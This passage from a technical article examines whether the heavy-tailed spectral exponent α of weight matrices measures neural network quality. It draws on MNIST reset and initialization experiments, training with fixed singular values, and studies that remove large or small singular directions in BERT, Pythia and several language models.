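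α can also be defended as a description of a layer, since a layer the network barely uses ought to look untrained, and an α of 9 correctly describes a layer that has been reset. This defence is fair, but it gives up the claim that α measures the layer's importance. Prakash and Martin make that claim when they describe α as a layer's individual contribution to the model's generalization, with smaller values being better. In the MNIST networks, resetting the first layer reduced performance by far the most, yet that layer had the highest α. The comparison is imperfect because the first layer has a different shape from the others. But the four 512 × 512 layers don't support the claim either, since their average exponents differ by less than 0.1 while the drop in performance after a reset ranges from 1.4 to 6.3 points.

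### Starting α and trained α

Most published models have an average α between 2 and 6. Experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that this range may partly reflect the spectra the models started with, and not only their quality. They trained 410 MNIST-type networks from 41 different starting spectra, which ranged from all singular values being equal to only one being non-zero. The final α generally rose with the starting α. The relation became clearer when they required at least 50 eigenvalues for each fit, except in the final layer, which has only ten.

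Networks that started with an average power-law exponent α above 6 learned the task, and their α drifted down towards the usual range. Some performed well even though their α was still outside that range when training ended. Since developers mostly use similar random initializations, their models would tend to end up with similar exponents even if α were unrelated to performance.

Networks that started with α between 1 and 3 failed to generalize and kept their low α. Part of that interval lies inside the recommended range, so these are further cases of networks that generalize poorly despite having a recommended exponent. They also show that the starting spectrum can matter a great deal. The procedure made the tail heavier by shrinking all the singular values except the largest. If only five of 512 singular values stayed near 1 and the rest were close to zero, a random input would lose about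 99 per cent of its squared length in each layer, and after several layers little signal would remain to learn from. The failures may therefore be due to vanishing signals rather than the exponent itself.

### Training with a fixed spectrum

To hold α constant, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained only the singular vectors of each layer and kept the singular values fixed at initialization. They report no meaningful difference in accuracy between networks with α of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20. The networks in the highest range reached 90.2 per cent accuracy.

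The fixed singular values in this comparison came from random initial matrices whose fitted α happened to fall in the desired range. All three groups therefore had spectra close to the Marchenko–Pastur law, with no pronounced heavy tail, and the differences in α mostly reflected the unreliability of the fit. The result shows that networks can learn reasonably well without a heavy tail, but it does not show that a heavy tail would make no difference.

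At about 90 per cent accuracy, there are also roughly three times as many errors as in ordinary training. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the gap to the strong regularising effect of fixed singular values. A more detailed experiment in their appendix supports the view that letting the singular values change helps. They started every singular value at 1 and trained different combinations of the three factors in W = UΣVᵀ, with ten runs for each.

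| Trained factors | Test accuracy | Average α after training |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| U only | 93.2% | About 100,000 |
| V only | 94.9% | About 100,000 |
| U and V | 95.5% | About 100,000 |
| U and singular values | 96.5% | 26.2 |
| V and singular values | 97.4% | 33.3 |
| All three | 97.5% | 34.5 |

(An α of 100,000 is what the fitting procedure returns when the eigenvalues are almost equal.)

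Most of the improvement came from rotating the singular vectors, and changing the singular values alone achieved little. Letting the singular values change as well still reduced the error rate from 4.5 to 2.5 per cent. The networks with all singular values fixed at 1 also did much better than those with fixed random spectra. Scale may be one reason, since the mean eigenvalue of a 512 × 512 layer under the default initialization is 1/3 instead of 1, so signals would shrink faster from layer to layer.

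The networks in the last row are arguably the best counterexample in the paper. Their layers had an average α of 34.5, compared with 4.2 for the 100 ordinary networks, yet they were slightly more accurate, and they were not damaged or reset after training. They show that good performance does not require α between 2 and 6, at least on an easy task.

Some methods for training language models also keep the singular values of weight matrices fixed. *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025) introduces POET, which keeps a random matrix W₀ fixed and trains two orthogonal matrices, R and P, so that the layer's weights are RW₀P. One version sets all the singular values of W₀ to 1. *POET-X* (2026), a more memory-efficient variant, describes training as changing the singular vectors while holding the singular values constant. *Pion* (2026) instead uses an update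 rule that preserves the spectrum, because optimizing the two orthogonal matrices causes stability problems. In exact arithmetic, a layer trained by any of these methods has the same α before and after training, so its α gives no information about how much it has learned.

### The claim that fails and the claim that survives

The experiments refute the claims that α alone measures a network's quality and that good performance requires α between 2 and 6. Some networks with α in that range performed at chance, and some accurate networks had α far outside it. Changing the architecture can also stop α from tracking performance, as *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* showed by replacing a normalization step.

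The spectrum may still have some causal role, since networks learned poorly from nearly rank-one starting spectra and learned best when their singular values were free to change. But there is no evidence that moving α into a particular range would by itself improve a network.

α still describes what ordinary training has done to a layer. In the MNIST networks, 512 × 512 layers began with a median α of about 9 and ended with an average near 4.2. In the runs that trained all three factors, average α fell from 249 after the first epoch to 34.5, while accuracy rose from 90.1 to 97.5 per cent. Mason-Williams and colleagues go too far when they call such measures unrelated to training, since they also suggest that SGD pushes spectra towards heavier tails. Among networks with the same architecture, initialization and optimiser, a smaller α can therefore indicate that training has reshaped a layer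 more, which may be enough to produce the correlations found within some model families.

Martin, Mahoney and their co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* came out a month before the critique. The resets are less of a problem for its free energy than for α, because the free energy uses only the final layer, and resetting that layer would break the assumption of an exact fit.

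### Removing large and small singular values

Even if α is a poor measure of quality, learned information could be concentrated in one part of the spectrum. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) looked for such a concentration in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the right singular vectors of each weight matrix with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, the vectors whose singular values lay outside the Marchenko–Pastur range had overlaps above 0.5 with one of those directions. A random vector in BERT's 768-dimensional space would have a largest overlap of only about 0.11. Pythia's attention-output matrix in block 10, whose spectrum stayed inside the range, had no notable overlap.

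They then tested whether the model's performance depends on these directions. They sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in all matrices of the same type, and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity sharply for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing groups of smaller singular values raised it less. But in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle.

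The shape of the matrix helps explain this. In a square random matrix, many singular values start near zero, so a small one is not unusual. In a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, they start between 0.5 and 1.5 times a common scale. Training can store information by pushing a singular value below this range, which makes the layer suppress one input direction relative to the others. In Pythia, the overlap for large singular values was already significant after 1,000 updates, but the overlap for the smallest ones developed late in training.

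Small singular values also matter more after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of its singular values before fine-tuning left accuracy within the normal variation between runs, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. Removing the largest tenth reduced accuracy in either order. Tail exponents describe only the upper end of the spectrum, so they don't capture any information a layer stores at the lower end.

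A layer whose spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law is not necessarily safe to compress, because a network can depend on a layer that has learned nothing. Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR10, freezing the first two layers of one at their random starting values. The ordinary network reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and the partly frozen one 46 per cent. They then removed singular values that made up 80 per cent of the total in those two layers. The ordinary network still reached 50 per cent, but the partly frozen one fell to chance. Its later layers had adapted during training to the particular random weights in the frozen layers, much as the neighbours of a randomized layer had in the MNIST networks.

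### Deleting the tail in language models

In September 2026, Shihab and colleagues made a smaller cut, deleting the top 1 per cent of singular directions from the query and key matrices of selected middle layers, which is two directions in an attention head with 128. These directions accounted for 31 to 41 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values, depending on the model. As a control, they subtracted a matrix with the same singular values as the deleted part but random singular vectors, and averaged the results over five draws.

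The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge), reading comprehension with calculation (DROP), difficult reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard) and a broad knowledge test answered step by step (MMLU). Each cell lists the scores of the original model, the model with the tail deleted and the random control, in that order.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-Mini |
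|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 57.8 / 32.7 / 55.2 | 76.4 / 43.7 / 72.4 | 55.6 / 29.8 / 52.9 | 65.4 / 39.2 / 62.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 62.4 / 43.8 / 59.8 | 68.5 / 48.6 / 65.6 | 61.2 / 34.0 / 58.4 | 58.1 / 51.8 / 55.3 |
| DROP | 52.6 / 29.3 / 49.9 | 56.8 / 34.2 / 53.7 | 49.8 / 23.0 / 46.7 | 44.7 / 24.0 / 42.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 51.7 / 31.6 / 49.4 | 59.4 / 31.5 / 55.5 | 52.1 / 25.7 / 49.3 | 47.5 / 20.0 / 44.2 |
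| MMLU | 65.0 / 38.1 / 59.7 | 69.9 / 36.0 / 66.3 | 67.8 / 58.5 / 62.7 | 55.3 / 25.0 / 54.3 |

Deleting the tail did more damage than the random control in all 20 cases, by between 3.5 and 30.3 points. The difference was statistically significant in all but two, Mistral on MMLU and Phi on ARC-Challenge. The damage also grew steadily with the size of the change. Halving the singular values in the tail lowered Llama's GSM8K score to 46.8, and deleting them lowered it to 32.7. Deleting the bottom half of the singular directions left the score at 57.9.

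Llama's general command of language declined much less, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.10. In a paired comparison of 400 answers, the share in which the model attached a value to the wrong person or object rose from 12 to 33 per cent. Its score for keeping track of who is who in a long text also fell, from 73.6 to 61.8 per cent, so the effect is not limited to mathematics.

Shihab and colleagues also replaced the tail with random directions that had the same singular values. Llama's average over the five tasks fell by 7.0 points, compared with 22.8 when the tail was deleted without replacement. This makes it harder to accept the obvious interpretation that deletion does damage because the deleted singular vectors carry learned information. Replacement removes the same vectors and adds noise, so under that interpretation it should do at least as much damage. The total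 size of the weights cannot explain the difference, because scaling up the remaining singular values after deletion did not help. Shihab and colleagues treat the 7-point drop as evidence that the learned directions matter, but they do not explain why replacing those directions is so much less harmful than deleting them.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The query and key edit lowers Llama's MMLU score by 26.9 points in the full results but by 13.8 points in a comparison with other parts of the network. Both drops are much larger than the one from the random control.

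The experiment also does not test whether heavier tails matter more than lighter ones. Shihab and colleagues chose layers partly for their low α, so they have no lighter-tailed layers for comparison. Making the same cut in layers with a large α would show whether the damage depends on the tail exponent or whether the largest singular directions are equally important in any layer.
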